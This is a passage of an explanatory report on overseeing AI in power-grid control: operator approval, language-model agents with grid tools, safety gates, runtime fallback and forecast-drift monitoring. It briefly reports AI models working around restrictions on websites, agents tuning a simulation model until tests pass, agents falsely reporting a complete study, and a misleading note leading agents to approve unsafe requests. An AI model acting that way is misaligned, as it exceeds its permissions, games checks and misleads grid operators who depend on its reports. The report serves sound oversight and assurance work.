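Showing uncertainty can help operators decide which recommendations to check, but only if the displayed uncertainty rises when the advice is worse. A tool that always shows "95 percent confident" gives the operator no reason to check any particular plan more closely. The 2021 competition shows how difficult it is, even in simulation, to make the displayed uncertainty match the quality of the advice. Simulating the plan with several forecasts would give the operator more independent evidence than the model's own confidence figure. If a reconfiguration relieves the overload in nine forecasts out of ten, the operator can examine the one in which it fails.

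When a tool offers several plans, as GridOptions does, the operator has to compare them instead of just approving one. The operator may notice, for example, that one plan cuts the overload slightly less but needs two switching actions instead of six. However, all the plans come from the same data and grid model, so an error in either can affect every plan. Comparing plans also takes time, which is why Koster and colleagues aim for a single plan in real time.

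Asking for the operator's view before showing any advice keeps them involved in solving the problem. The operator might have to mark the line that worries them most and the substation they would change. If the tool's advice differed, both the operator and the tool's developers would have a reason to find out why. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that measures of this kind reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. The participants were members of the public making decisions about food, and they liked the most effective designs least. A workload score of zero, like GridOptions', may therefore be a bad sign for oversight even if it reflects good usability.

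Asking the operator for a view before every recommendation would be impractical. A control room could ask before one recommendation in ten, chosen at random, and before every plan involving an arrangement that the operator had not used before. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest an alert for such plans.

Simulator drills without the AI are the most direct way to maintain operators' skill, and they show whether the manual fallback still works. A company could time operators on the same kinds of overload before introducing the adviser and every six months afterwards. If the typical time to find a workable plan rose from 12 minutes to 20, operators could no longer take over from the adviser in an emergency that gave them 15 minutes to act. The company would then have to add practice or schedule shifts without the tool.

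### Testing whether oversight works

The share of approvals that are correct is a poor measure of oversight. If 99 recommendations in 100 are good, an operator who approves everything without looking is right 99 percent of the time. A useful test has to measure how often operators refuse bad advice and how often they refuse good advice.

Bad advice is too rare in service to measure how often operators catch it, so trainers would have to plant it in a simulator. By the 3/n rule, operators would have to catch 60 bad recommendations in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they miss fewer than 1 in 20. If one recommendation in ten is bad, the test needs 600 recommendations, or 75 for each of TenneT's eight operators. The test takes a few days, far less than demonstrating a low failure rate for the AI itself.

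The planted errors should resemble the adviser's real ones. Some should be obvious, such as a plan that disconnects a town, and others plausible, such as a plan that relieves the current overload but leaves the network unable to withstand the next failure. Even then, the test would probably overstate how often operators catch errors, because they would expect errors and meet them more often than in normal work. Pooling results across operators could also hide one who misses most of the bad plans.

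Researchers need a group working without the adviser to find out whether it helps. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a study in a simulated chemical plant that provides a model. The study divided 92 participants into four equal groups with different levels of support, and one group had an AI adviser. The participants' average age was 25 and only some knew control-room work, so a grid company would want to repeat the design with its own staff. With eight operators, it could have each person work both with and without the tool, on different problems.

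### When approval makes matters worse

One drawback of mandatory approval is delay. The 2026 competition program made 99 percent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds, while RTE's researchers assume that a person needs more than ten minutes to study a problem. In their simulators, a moderately overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes, which leaves time for approval. In the 2026 version, however, a line carrying more than twice its limit disconnects immediately, before anyone could approve a response. The Iberian blackout of 2025 also happened too quickly for operators to approve a response.

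Operators can also refuse good advice. Suppose 10 recommendations in 1,000 are bad, and the operator catches 6 of them but refuses 5 percent of the 990 good ones, or about 50. Requiring operator approval then reduces total harm only if a bad action does more than about eight times as much harm as a needless refusal.

For congestion expected tomorrow, carrying out a bad plan is almost certainly worse than refusing a good one, because a bad plan could start a cascade, whereas refusing a good one means paying generators to change their output. In an emergency, refusing a good plan may cause the same cascade as accepting a bad one. With the figures above, requiring operator approval would then prevent 6 blackouts and cause up to 50. The argument against mandatory approval is therefore convincing when time is very short, inaction is as dangerous as a wrong action, and tests have shown that the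 AI is right more often than the operator. Few advisory tools have undergone tests that could show this.

The operator can instead approve plans before they are needed. In the same-day cooperation that Koster and colleagues propose, the operator adopts a set of plans hours ahead, and the software raises an alert if new forecasts go beyond the plans' limits. A company could also let software carry out an approved plan automatically when a particular line failed, much like a remedial action scheme. The operator would have time to question each plan, and engineers could simulate the effect of carrying it out by mistake. If conditions moved outside those the operator had approved, the software would have to withdraw the plan and tell the operator at once.

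## Language-model agents with access to grid tools

GridOptions can only suggest changes to substations, so an operator knows what kind of plan to expect from it. An agent built on a language model chooses its own steps, which makes it harder to predict. Most grid agents so far run studies, which leaves engineers time to check the results. For agents that propose actions, researchers are building gates, programs that test each action before it reaches any equipment. These gates depend on accurate data. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) found that false data can make an ordinary gate approve 95 percent of unsafe requests.

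### From a request to a result

A language model produces text, and the agent's software treats some of that text as commands to other programs. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an agent of this kind. When an engineer asks it to solve a standard test network with 118 buses, the agent identifies the network, plans the steps and calls a conventional program for optimal power flow. Ordinary code checks that the program found a solution and that supply matches demand. The agent then writes a summary from the program's stored figures. If the engineer asks which failures are most dangerous, a second agent simulates the loss of each line and ranks the results.

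All six language models that Jin and colleagues tested solved the 118-bus case. In the study of failures, five of them identified the same five critical lines and reported a worst overload of 137 percent. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, listed a different line in place of one of these and reported 165 percent. The power-flow program returns the same output for the same input, so the difference probably came from the inputs the agent gave it or how the agent interpreted the results.

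In one logged run, the agent reported a valid solution with no violated limits, but also 4,242 MW of demand and only 3,868 MW of generation. Generation has to cover demand plus losses, so at least one figure did not measure what its label described. The agent pointed out the gap and listed possible causes. Taking every number from a trusted program prevents invented figures, but someone still has to check that the figures are consistent with each other.

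The French grid operator RTE is preparing agents for its own studies. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes how they are connected to RTE's simulation software through 34 tools. A planning agent splits a request, such as an N-1 study, into steps and shows the user the plan. Once the user approves it, another agent loads the network, lists the failures, runs the simulation and retrieves the results. The process has worked on test networks and on full-size RTE grids, but Picault and Goubet have not yet measured how often the results are right.

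A full study produces more output than a language model can read at once, so RTE's software filters out limits that are not binding. The agent might therefore never see a line loaded to 99 percent unless it requested details. The software can also export a study as a Python program, which lets an engineer repeat the work without the agent.

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having agents correct overloads and voltages outside their limits. A planner proposes switching lines, using batteries or, as a last resort, disconnecting customers. An executor tries the plan on a copy of the network, and a validator reverses it if problems remain or new ones appear. All the tests used simulated networks, and the researchers call the system an exploration, not a finished product.

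### Scores on PowerAgentBench

PowerAgentBench is a pair of tests for such agents. In the first, *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), agents had to find the 20 most damaging double outages on a 39-bus network. The network's 46 lines and transformers form 1,035 pairs, and an agent could simulate only 80 of them. A pair counted only if the agent had simulated it and included it in the final report.

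| Agent or method | Share of the 20 worst pairs reported with evidence |
|---|---|
| Most heavily loaded lines first, no language model | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

The agents had a tool that ranked pairs by loading, so any of them could have matched the best score by simulating the first 80 pairs the tool listed. Command-R simulated 13 percent of the worst pairs but submitted a report for only one of the eight versions of the network. None of the language-model agents tried to reduce the danger they found, although they had a tool for adjusting generation.

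The simplified test ignores voltage, and its network is small enough that a computer can easily simulate all 1,035 pairs. A grid with 10,000 lines would have about 50 million pairs, so choosing which to simulate would matter a great deal. The scores date from June 2026, and newer models may do better.

The second test, *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), concerns the seconds after a disturbance. In one task, agents had five attempts to repair a computer model of a solar plant that failed all eight of its quality tests, and they could change four control settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 repaired the model in all ten runs, and Haiku 4.5 in nine. In another task, agents had to pick the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and evaluate remedies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 succeeded in all ten runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine,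 and Haiku 4.5 in seven. The small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed every time, mostly because it could not operate the simulation software.

Ten successes in ten runs are still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26 percent. The repair task also shows the danger of judging an agent by whether its work passes tests. Opus and Sonnet typically arrived at different settings, and both sets passed, but a planner needs the settings the real plant uses. If an agent tunes the computer model until it passes and nobody changes the real plant to match, studies will show the plant as stable when it may in fact oscillate.

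### What is new for assurance

Language models are often not repeatable, so the same request can lead to different steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge agents by their success over repeated runs and do not expect identical transcripts. Engineers investigating an incident may be unable to reproduce what an agent did, so they need a complete log of its commands and results.

Agents can also make plausible false statements. For example, an agent might report that a network survives any single failure when the simulation had stopped halfway through the list of failures to test. The report would read like a correct one, and only checking it against the simulation's records would expose the error.

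Open-ended tool use makes testing harder. With RTE's 34 tools, an agent can choose among 45 million sequences of five calls, even before it picks a line or a setting. Mistakes also build up, so an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 20-step study without error only 82 percent of the time. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) add in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that some actions cannot be undone. Restrictions may not stop an agent. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions on real websites.

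Finally, a supplier can update a model that it hosts, and the agent may then act differently on the same task. The company would be using a model it had not tested. The company could avoid this by insisting on a fixed version or running the model on its own computers. Otherwise, its change-control process would have to treat every update as a new model.

### Rules outside the model

Some of these problems have a fairly simple remedy, which is to enforce rules in ordinary code that the agent cannot change. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built such a layer for an agent that works with a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid. It enforces four rules:

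- The agent can use only tools on an approved list.
- It must stop after a set number of steps.
- Any action with effects outside the analysis needs an operator's approval, which is valid once and only for that exact action.
- The layer itself inserts every number in the answer, from the results of the calculations.

The rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the layer, the agent carried out the action without asking for approval in all 45 runs that required it. Without the layer, only 39 percent of the agent's answers contained numbers that the calculations supported. The layer added at most 16 milliseconds per request.

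One would hope for this result from conventional code, and it is little evidence that the agent's work is correct. In the main set of 590 runs, the rules never failed, but the agent completed only 93.7 percent of the tasks successfully. An operator could still approve a bad action, especially given automation bias. To catch bad actions, the layer would also need to check how they would affect the grid.

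### Handing over to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance adds that check and a fallback while the system runs. Xia traces the idea to the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. In Simplex, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system in normal conditions. A monitor tracks the system's state, and if it detects a problem, a simple, verified controller takes over. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but not the complex one.

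The monitor must hand over to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system within its limits. Suppose voltage must stay below 420 kilovolts and can rise by at most 0.5 kilovolts a second. If the simple controller needs 10 seconds to connect a reactor, voltage could rise by 5 kilovolts in that time. If the monitor checks every 2 seconds, voltage could rise by another kilovolt before the handover. The monitor's threshold therefore has to be 414 kilovolts. At the maximum rate of rise, a threshold of 419 would leave too little time to connect the reactor.

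If an agent reconfigures a grid, the simple fallback controller has to take over the grid in whatever arrangement the agent left it. Engineers would therefore have to restrict the agent to arrangements in which they had tested that controller.

### Testing an action on a model of the grid

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a gate that checks individual commands. The agent has no direct access to equipment and can propose only four actions: changing a generator's output, opening a line, disconnecting some customers or doing nothing. The gate first checks that the command is complete and its values are in range. It then simulates the command on a model of the grid's current state, using a simplified power-flow calculation. It releases the command only if the network stays connected, no line or generator exceeds its limit, and the disconnected load stays within a set allowance.

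If a command fails the gate's check, the gate does nothing to the grid. It lists the violated limits and refers the matter to an operator or a separately certified controller. A company would have to provide that controller itself wherever doing nothing could be dangerous.

Rafy tested the TwinGridShield gate on a 14-bus network with 1,000 proposals, half of them under simulated attack. A program generated the proposals at random, so the test does not measure how often a language model would propose something unsafe. In the attacked half, 421 proposals were unsafe. A check of only the command's format let all 421 through, and a filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 through. TwinGridShield blocked all 421 and did not block any safe proposal.

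That perfect score shows only that the gate applied its rules correctly, because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which proposals were unsafe. When the gate's model differed from the simulated grid, it approved some unsafe actions:

| Size of the error | Unsafe actions approved, wrong load readings | Unsafe actions approved, line limits set too high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
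| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Wrong load readings did less harm because errors at different buses partly cancelled out. Overstated line limits all make the gate more likely to approve an action. If the model gives a line a limit of 100 MW but the line can safely carry only 80 MW, the gate will approve a flow of 90 MW. A safety margin would help, but it would also block some safe actions on lines whose limits are correct.

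The simplified power flow leaves out voltage, so this version of the gate could not have detected the danger in Spain in 2025. The gate also does not simulate a further failure after the action, so it could approve a command that leaves the network in breach of the N-1 rule.

### Checking against independent evidence

Xia studied what happens when the agent and the gate share the same bad data. The simulated local network had 26 solar installations, and its operator limited their exports to keep voltage below 105 percent of its nominal value. Xia generated 1,654 requests for the operator to relax some of those export limits. Granting any of them would bring the voltage close to 105 percent or slightly above it.

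The ordinary gate used a detailed power-flow model and the usual statistical tests for bad measurements. With correct data, it approved 3 percent of unsafe requests and rejected 3 percent of safe ones. With falsified solar readings, it approved 95 percent of unsafe requests.

The improved gate adds readings from four customers' smart meters, which reach the operator through a separate channel. It chooses meters where the model predicts the largest rise in voltage, and adds the predicted rise to each reading. Suppose the model predicts a rise of 2 percentage points and false data put the present voltage at 102.5 percent. The ordinary gate calculates 104.5 percent and approves the request. If a meter shows 103.5 percent, the improved gate calculates 105.5 percent and rejects it. When a request passes this check, the gate allows a quarter or half of the requested increase and compares the measured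 change with the prediction before allowing the rest.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, falsified readings | Safe requests rejected, correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Ordinary, re-reading the suspect channel | 94% | 3% |
| Smart meters and a partial trial | 3% | 22% |

The meter check rejected 22 percent of safe requests, but every safe request in the test would have brought voltage within 1 percent of the limit. It almost never rejects safe requests that would keep voltage farther from the limit. When Xia instead fed the same four meter readings into the state estimator, the false readings largely outweighed them. With both methods tuned to reject a similar share of safe requests, the estimator let through 32 percent of unsafe requests and the direct meter check let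 through 8 percent.

Attackers who knew the improved gate's design got 20 percent of unsafe requests past it, even after Xia had closed one gap. When an honest mistake in the records put a solar plant on the wrong one of the network's three phases, the ordinary gate approved 42 percent of unsafe requests and the improved gate approved 12 percent. The same records list each meter's phase, so the meters were not fully independent of them.

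Xia also put three Claude models in the agent's role. They could consult the smart meters, and usually did so when there was no gate. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with falsified readings caused a violation. But when the data included a misleading note, Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests in full and Sonnet 5.5 approved one. In all the trials where the gate reviewed the agents' decisions, it removed seven violations and added none. When the agents could call the gate as a tool, they did so in at least 93 percent of cases, and making its use compulsory did not reduce violations. The main benefit of enforcement is that safety no longer depends on the agent choosing to check.

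### Why agreement between models adds little

Replacing such a gate with several language models that must all agree would reduce independent mistakes but not errors the models share. Suppose each model wrongly approves 5 percent of unsafe requests when the data are right, and these mistakes are independent. Suppose also that the data are false 1 percent of the time, and that every model then approves. One model alone would wrongly approve about 6 percent of unsafe requests. Requiring three to agree would lower this to about 1 percent, and requiring ten would still leave it at about 1 percent. Voting among relays likewise does not help when all have the same wrong setting.

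In 2003, MISO's state estimator treated a disconnected line as in service. Agents relying on its output would all have made the same mistake, however many there were. The validator in *Grid-Agent* has a similar limitation because it tests plans on a copy of the planner's network data. A voltmeter on a separate channel could do more to reveal such an error than adding more models.

### The agencies' guidance and the case for bounded autonomy

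In December 2025, nine national security and cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, led by the American agency CISA, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently, and concludes that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such settings.

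The guidance also advises companies to limit AI's active control when no person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. AI-enabled processes need a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and companies should set the performance and safety thresholds that trigger the switch. The agencies expect language models to work mainly in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the control system. That description covers an agent that runs planning studies but not one that can open a line.

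Supporters of more autonomy argue that grids are becoming too complex for existing methods. Zhang and colleagues say that conventional optimisation struggles with large numbers of switches and adjustable transformers and cannot easily use operators' practical knowledge. They see a need for rapid, adaptive responses. In the more cautious designs by Mylonas and Rafy, the agent makes proposals, but separate code or a person decides what to release. Al-Refai and colleagues want graded certification like that in aviation.

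A gate narrows the disagreement because the final safety decision then rests with conventional code, but some disagreement remains because the gate can be missing a limit or using false data. The argument from speed is also weak for the agents tested so far. On the short-circuit task, the median run took 6 to 12 minutes, depending on the model. Agents this slow could not have helped during the Iberian collapse, and when they do have time to work, an operator usually has time to review the proposal.

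Bounded autonomy makes more sense for frequent, small decisions like those in Xia's study. An operator could not carefully review hundreds of export requests an hour, and a wrong approval in the tests raised voltage to at most 106.5 percent of nominal in one local network. The fallback is also simple, because the old export limit stays in place if the gate rejects a request or the meters do not respond. This wastes some solar power but leaves the voltage unchanged.

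## Load forecasting: detecting that a deployed model no longer fits

Nobody can test a forecast until the demand it predicts has occurred, whereas a gate can test a switching command before it takes effect. A forecasting model therefore needs closer monitoring after deployment than most other AI on the grid. It is also easier to monitor, because its predictions can be compared with new outcomes every day. Researchers were using neural networks to forecast electricity demand by 1991, and good models have since failed when conditions changed.

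### The lockdowns of 2020

When France locked down in March 2020, businesses closed and every day's electricity demand began to look like a Saturday's. The average error of French forecasting models rose from its usual level of about 1 percent to around 5 percent in the first weeks of lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested ways to adapt a type of model that the electricity company EDF uses. The model adds up separate effects for the time of year, the day of the week, temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. They trained a separate model for each half-hour of the day on data from 2012 to August 2019. The table gives average errors as a percentage of demand.

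| Forecast | September 1, 2019 to March 15, 2020 | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Model adjusted after each new observation | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| The same, with the lockdown date supplied | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Simple model using only past demand | 4.10 | 5.44 | 5.59 |

The adjusted models used a Kalman filter, which revises its estimates a little after every observation. Large revisions would follow a real change quickly but would also respond to random errors in stable periods. The researchers avoided that compromise by allowing one very large revision on the date of the lockdown. They already knew the date and its importance, so the 2.73 percent shows how well a model can adapt after a change is correctly detected, but not how to detect one. They also used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors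 in daily operation would have been larger.

### Three kinds of change

A model can stop fitting because its inputs change, because the relation between inputs and demand changes, or because people start using the forecast differently.

Changed inputs are the easiest to detect. If a model's training data contain no temperature above 38°C and tomorrow's forecast is 41°C, a few lines of code can flag the problem a day ahead. Demand may still respond to heat as it always has, but the model has no examples from that range.

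When the relation between the inputs and demand changes, every input can still look normal. A mild Tuesday in lockdown had an ordinary date and temperature but unusually low demand. Rooftop solar has a similar effect, but more gradually. Grid companies usually measure what customers draw from the network, which is their consumption minus what their own panels produce. Suppose a region had 1,000 MW of panels during the training period and now has 1,600 MW, but the model does not account for the growth. On a sunny day, with the panels at 70 percent of capacity, the noon forecast will be 420 MW too high. On a dark day, with the panels at 10 percent, it will be 60 MW too high, and at night the panels cause no error. An average over all hours would hide most of the problem, so the company has to track errors by hour and by weather.

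Batteries can change demand faster because their owners respond to prices and can switch strategy overnight. ERCOT expects it will have to tune machine-learning models continuously because the grid keeps changing.

A forecast can become dangerous when it is put to a new use, even if its errors stay the same. A 2 percent error may do no harm in a forecast built for scheduling maintenance, but it could leave the network short of reserve if the company later used that forecast to decide how much reserve to buy. Error monitoring cannot detect a change of use, so someone has to keep a list of who uses each forecast and for what.

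People may also act on a forecast in ways that change the outcome. According to CNA's *Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions*, OpenAI has agreed to cut what a planned 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia draws from the grid by up to 1 gigawatt during grid stress. Suppose a forecast of 40,000 MW prompts an operator to request such a cut, and demand then reaches 39,000 MW. The forecast was right about demand without the cut, but the records show an error of 1,000 MW. If the model is retrained on those records, it may predict 39,000 MW next time, and the operator may not request the cut. Adding requested reductions back to measured demand before scoring or retraining the model can prevent this.

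### Data centres

CNA cites an estimate that American data centres will use between 383 and 793 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from at most 192 in 2024. That range is too wide for forecasters to simply extrapolate from past growth.

Data centres can also change their demand within a second or so when a fault makes the grid's voltage dip. This is a problem for planners' disturbance simulations, which are separate from daily demand forecasts. NERC found that grid modelling tools could not predict how about 77 percent of operating data-centre load (25,504 of 33,282 MW) would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. This does not mean that 77 percent of the load would disconnect.

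In 2024, a transmission line fault led about 1,500 MW of data centres to disconnect at once, the American Public Power Association reported. NERC's *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations* (2025) describes multiple unexpected load reductions of more than 1,000 MW, most of them in 2024 or 2025. Planners struggle to model these reductions because similar voltage dips produce very different ones, according to ERCOT slides published by the CIGRE US National Committee (2025). The differences may come from protection systems inside the sites that ERCOT cannot see. Felter adds in *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* that grid companies often have no direct contact with the owners of large loads and few recordings of how those loads behave in disturbances.

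A site's behaviour can change even if its size does not. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert at the highest level, recommends that planners review their studies when an owner repurposes a site, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. Companies had to report their progress by August 3, 2026, but they do not have to take the recommended actions. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* reports that NERC planned to write mandatory standards by the end of the year, and that these could take effect in 2027 if FERC approves them.

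### Three checks on a working forecast

The simplest check compares the model with a crude benchmark. The company averages the errors of both over a recent window, divides the model's average by the benchmark's, and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a set limit. Using a ratio allows for weeks in which demand was hard for any method to predict. In the French data, where the benchmark ignored the weather, the frozen model's error was 34 percent of the benchmark's before the lockdown, 89 percent in the first month of lockdown and 56 percent after that.

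A longer averaging window delays the alarm. Suppose the model's error jumps from 1.39 to 4.83 percent and the company raises an alarm when the average passes 2.5 percent. A 7-day average passes it on the third day and a 28-day average on the tenth. The shorter window also produces more false alarms, because a few unusual days can push its average past the threshold.

When a forecast gives a range, such as 38,000 to 41,000 MW with 90 percent probability, the company can also count how often demand falls outside it. Over 50 days, an accurate 90 percent range should miss about five times. If the days are independent, ten or more misses would occur by chance only about 2.5 percent of the time. The company should count misses above and below the range separately, because unexpectedly high demand uses up reserve. It should also track the width of the range, because a range that is too wide to be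 useful will have few misses.

A cumulative-sum test is better at finding a small, lasting error. Each day the company adds the latest error to a running total, after subtracting an allowance for ordinary variation:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

Here eₜ is actual demand minus the forecast on day t, and k is the allowance, usually half the smallest lasting error the company wants to detect. The company raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. S cannot fall below zero, so a long run of demand below forecast does not build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm. To detect forecasts that are too high, the company keeps a second total with the sign of each error reversed.

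### From first deviation to alarm

Suppose a company forecasts its daily evening peak with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 200 MW. Then a data centre missing from the model starts to draw 200 MW every evening. The company uses k = 100 MW and h = 800 MW, and the running total is zero when the data centre starts.

| Day | Error (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 50 |
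| 2 | 420 | 370 |
| 3 | −40 | 230 |
| 4 | 310 | 440 |
| 5 | 180 | 520 |
| 6 | 350 | 770 |
| 7 | 90 | 760 |
| 8 | 290 | 950 |
| 9 | 230 | 1,080 |

The alarm comes on day 8. No single day's error would have attracted much attention, because even in normal times an error of 420 MW or more in either direction occurs about once a month.

A lower threshold would have triggered the alarm sooner but also caused more false alarms. The averages in this table assume that errors are independent and normally distributed.

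| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a 200 MW shift | Alarm in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 MW | 4 months | 6 days | Day 6 |
| 800 MW | 11 months | 8 days | Day 8 |
| 1,000 MW | 2.5 years | 10 days | Day 9 |

Real forecast errors are seldom independent, and Obst and colleagues found that theirs were correlated over time. A cold spell can make forecasts too low for a week and set off an alarm although nothing lasting has changed. The company should therefore choose its threshold by replaying the test on several years of its own errors. It also has to account for the number of tests it runs. If each of 48 half-hourly models has a false alarm every 11 months, staff will face about one a week, or two a week if they test in both directions, and may well stop investigating alarms.

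Delay is also a risk, because until the alarm the company has on average 200 MW less reserve than it believes. A grid company knows when it connects a 200 MW customer and can add the load to the forecast from the first day, so it should need the statistical test only for changes that nobody reported.

### What to do after an alarm

After an alarm, staff should check the data first. ERCOT found that most anomalies in its market prices came from wrong input data, and that some problems could go undetected for more than six months. If a faulty meter caused the alarm, retraining the model on that meter's readings would make the forecast worse.

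If the data are sound, the company should protect its reserve before it knows the cause. In the example, the errors up to the alarm average about 220 MW, give or take roughly 140 MW. The company could add 220 MW to the forecast and buy another 140 MW of reserve until it knows more. Somebody needs the authority to do that quickly. ERCOT calculates its need for reserve services once a year, and it says this annual calculation can underestimate what the system needs at times.

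The company also needs a fallback, such as a simpler model or an experienced forecaster. Even a poor forecast can help if its errors differ from the main model's. Obst and colleagues included a forecast that treated every day as a Saturday. Its average error in the first month of lockdown was 6.09 percent, worse than the frozen model's. But it was too low when the other forecasts were too high, and adding it to a weighted combination cut the combined error from 3.01 to 2.54 percent.

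Retraining is difficult at first because there are few data from the new conditions. Italy locked down a week before France, so the researchers adjusted the French model by the change they had measured in Italy. On the first two days, the adjusted model's typical error was 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the unadjusted model. From mid-April, however, the adjusted model's average error was about twice as large as the unadjusted model's, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. An emergency correction like this should therefore have a set end date.

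Before a retrained model replaces the old one, the company should revalidate it by running both on days that neither used in training, and report the results for days of scarce reserve separately. It should also test the new model on conditions from before the change, since they may return. For example, a model trained only on lockdown data would have failed when offices reopened.

### When emergencies are too rare to measure

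All these checks need a steady supply of outcomes, but a forecast for extreme cold might have only five relevant days a year. If its chance of a dangerous error on such a day rose from 5 to 20 percent, the company would still have a 33 percent chance of seeing no dangerous errors in a whole year. If it waited for two dangerous errors before acting, it would wait two years on average.

If the forecast has become worse on moderately cold days, it has probably become worse on extremely cold ones too, although good results on moderate days prove little about extreme ones. The company can also test the forecast by replaying old emergencies with today's solar panels, batteries and data centres added. But nobody has seen how the new equipment behaves in such weather, so the replay depends on assumptions.

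NERC recommends collecting evidence about data centres before an emergency. Where possible, the transmission owner would test a new site at full load and at no load, and with the voltage 10 percent above and 10 percent below normal. Instruments would then record how the site responds to faults. Minor faults happen often enough to provide useful data, but planners cannot simply scale up the results. According to the ERCOT slides from the CIGRE US National Committee, most faults affect one of the three phases, and a fault on all three would cause even larger reductions in load.

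The alert also lists changes that should prompt new studies even if nothing has gone wrong, namely growth, altered settings or equipment, and a new purpose for the site. A company could likewise revalidate its cold-weather forecast whenever, say, the number of electrically heated homes has grown by 10 percent.

### When the supplier changes the model

A forecast can also get worse because someone has changed the model. North American utilities manage changes to their more important control systems under NERC's cybersecurity standard CIP-010. The current version, CIP-010-4, requires them to keep a baseline record of each system's operating system or firmware, installed software and version numbers, open network ports and security patches. They must authorise any change to the baseline and verify that the system's security controls still work.

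A model update can leave every item in that record unchanged. The forecasting program may keep its version number and load a new file of weights, or the supplier may update a model on its own servers that the utility reaches through the same port. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article from the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, gives two more examples: a supplier may activate an extra feature in software that has already passed the utility's review, or staff may give an approved tool access to more data. A careful utility could list the weights as software, but the standard does not clearly require it to. Many forecasting tools also run on business computers that the standard does not cover.

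The next version of the standard may let more model changes through. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved it in March, partly because a fixed baseline works poorly for virtual machines that are no longer tied to particular servers. The new version takes effect in 2028, although utilities may adopt it earlier. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives May 26, 2026 as the order's effective date, and the first of three early adoption dates is six months later.

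NERC's *CIP-010-5* drops the baseline list and covers changes that alter the behaviour of cybersecurity controls, as the utility defines them. An update that made every forecast 500 MW too low but did not affect passwords, network access or malware protection would probably fall outside the rule. Even for a change within the rule, the required tests cover the security controls, not the forecast. The utility must also verify who supplied new software and that nobody has tampered with it, but a badly trained model from the real supplier would pass both checks.

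Another standard, CIP-015-1, concerns monitoring inside a utility's networks. *A Tale of Two Baselines* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2025) contrasts the baseline in CIP-015-1, which describes normal network activity, with the one in CIP-010-4, which is a record of configuration. Neither baseline would reveal that a forecast had become less accurate if it still arrived over the usual connection.

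These limits are reasonable for cybersecurity standards, but they mean that compliance is not evidence that a model still forecasts well. A utility can detect unannounced updates itself by storing the inputs for 200 past days and rerunning the model on them every night. A frozen forecasting model normally gives the same output for the same input, so any difference would show that someone had changed the model or the software around it. The utility could then use its fallback until the new version passes revalidation.

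### Continuous learning or frozen releases

In the French results, the continuously adjusted model had smaller errors than the frozen one in all three periods, including the quiet months before the lockdown. TR 5469, the guide to AI in functional safety, would not allow continuous learning for a forecast that sets reserves. In March 2020, a company that followed the guide strictly would have had to keep the frozen model, or correct it by hand, until it had validated a replacement.

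But a model that learns continuously also learns from bad data. If a meter's readings drift downwards, the forecasts will follow them and the recorded errors will stay small, so the cumulative-sum test may never raise an alarm. Frozen releases with version numbers make such problems easier to trace. Engineers can replay an incident on the exact model that was running, and if a release performs badly they can go back to the previous one.

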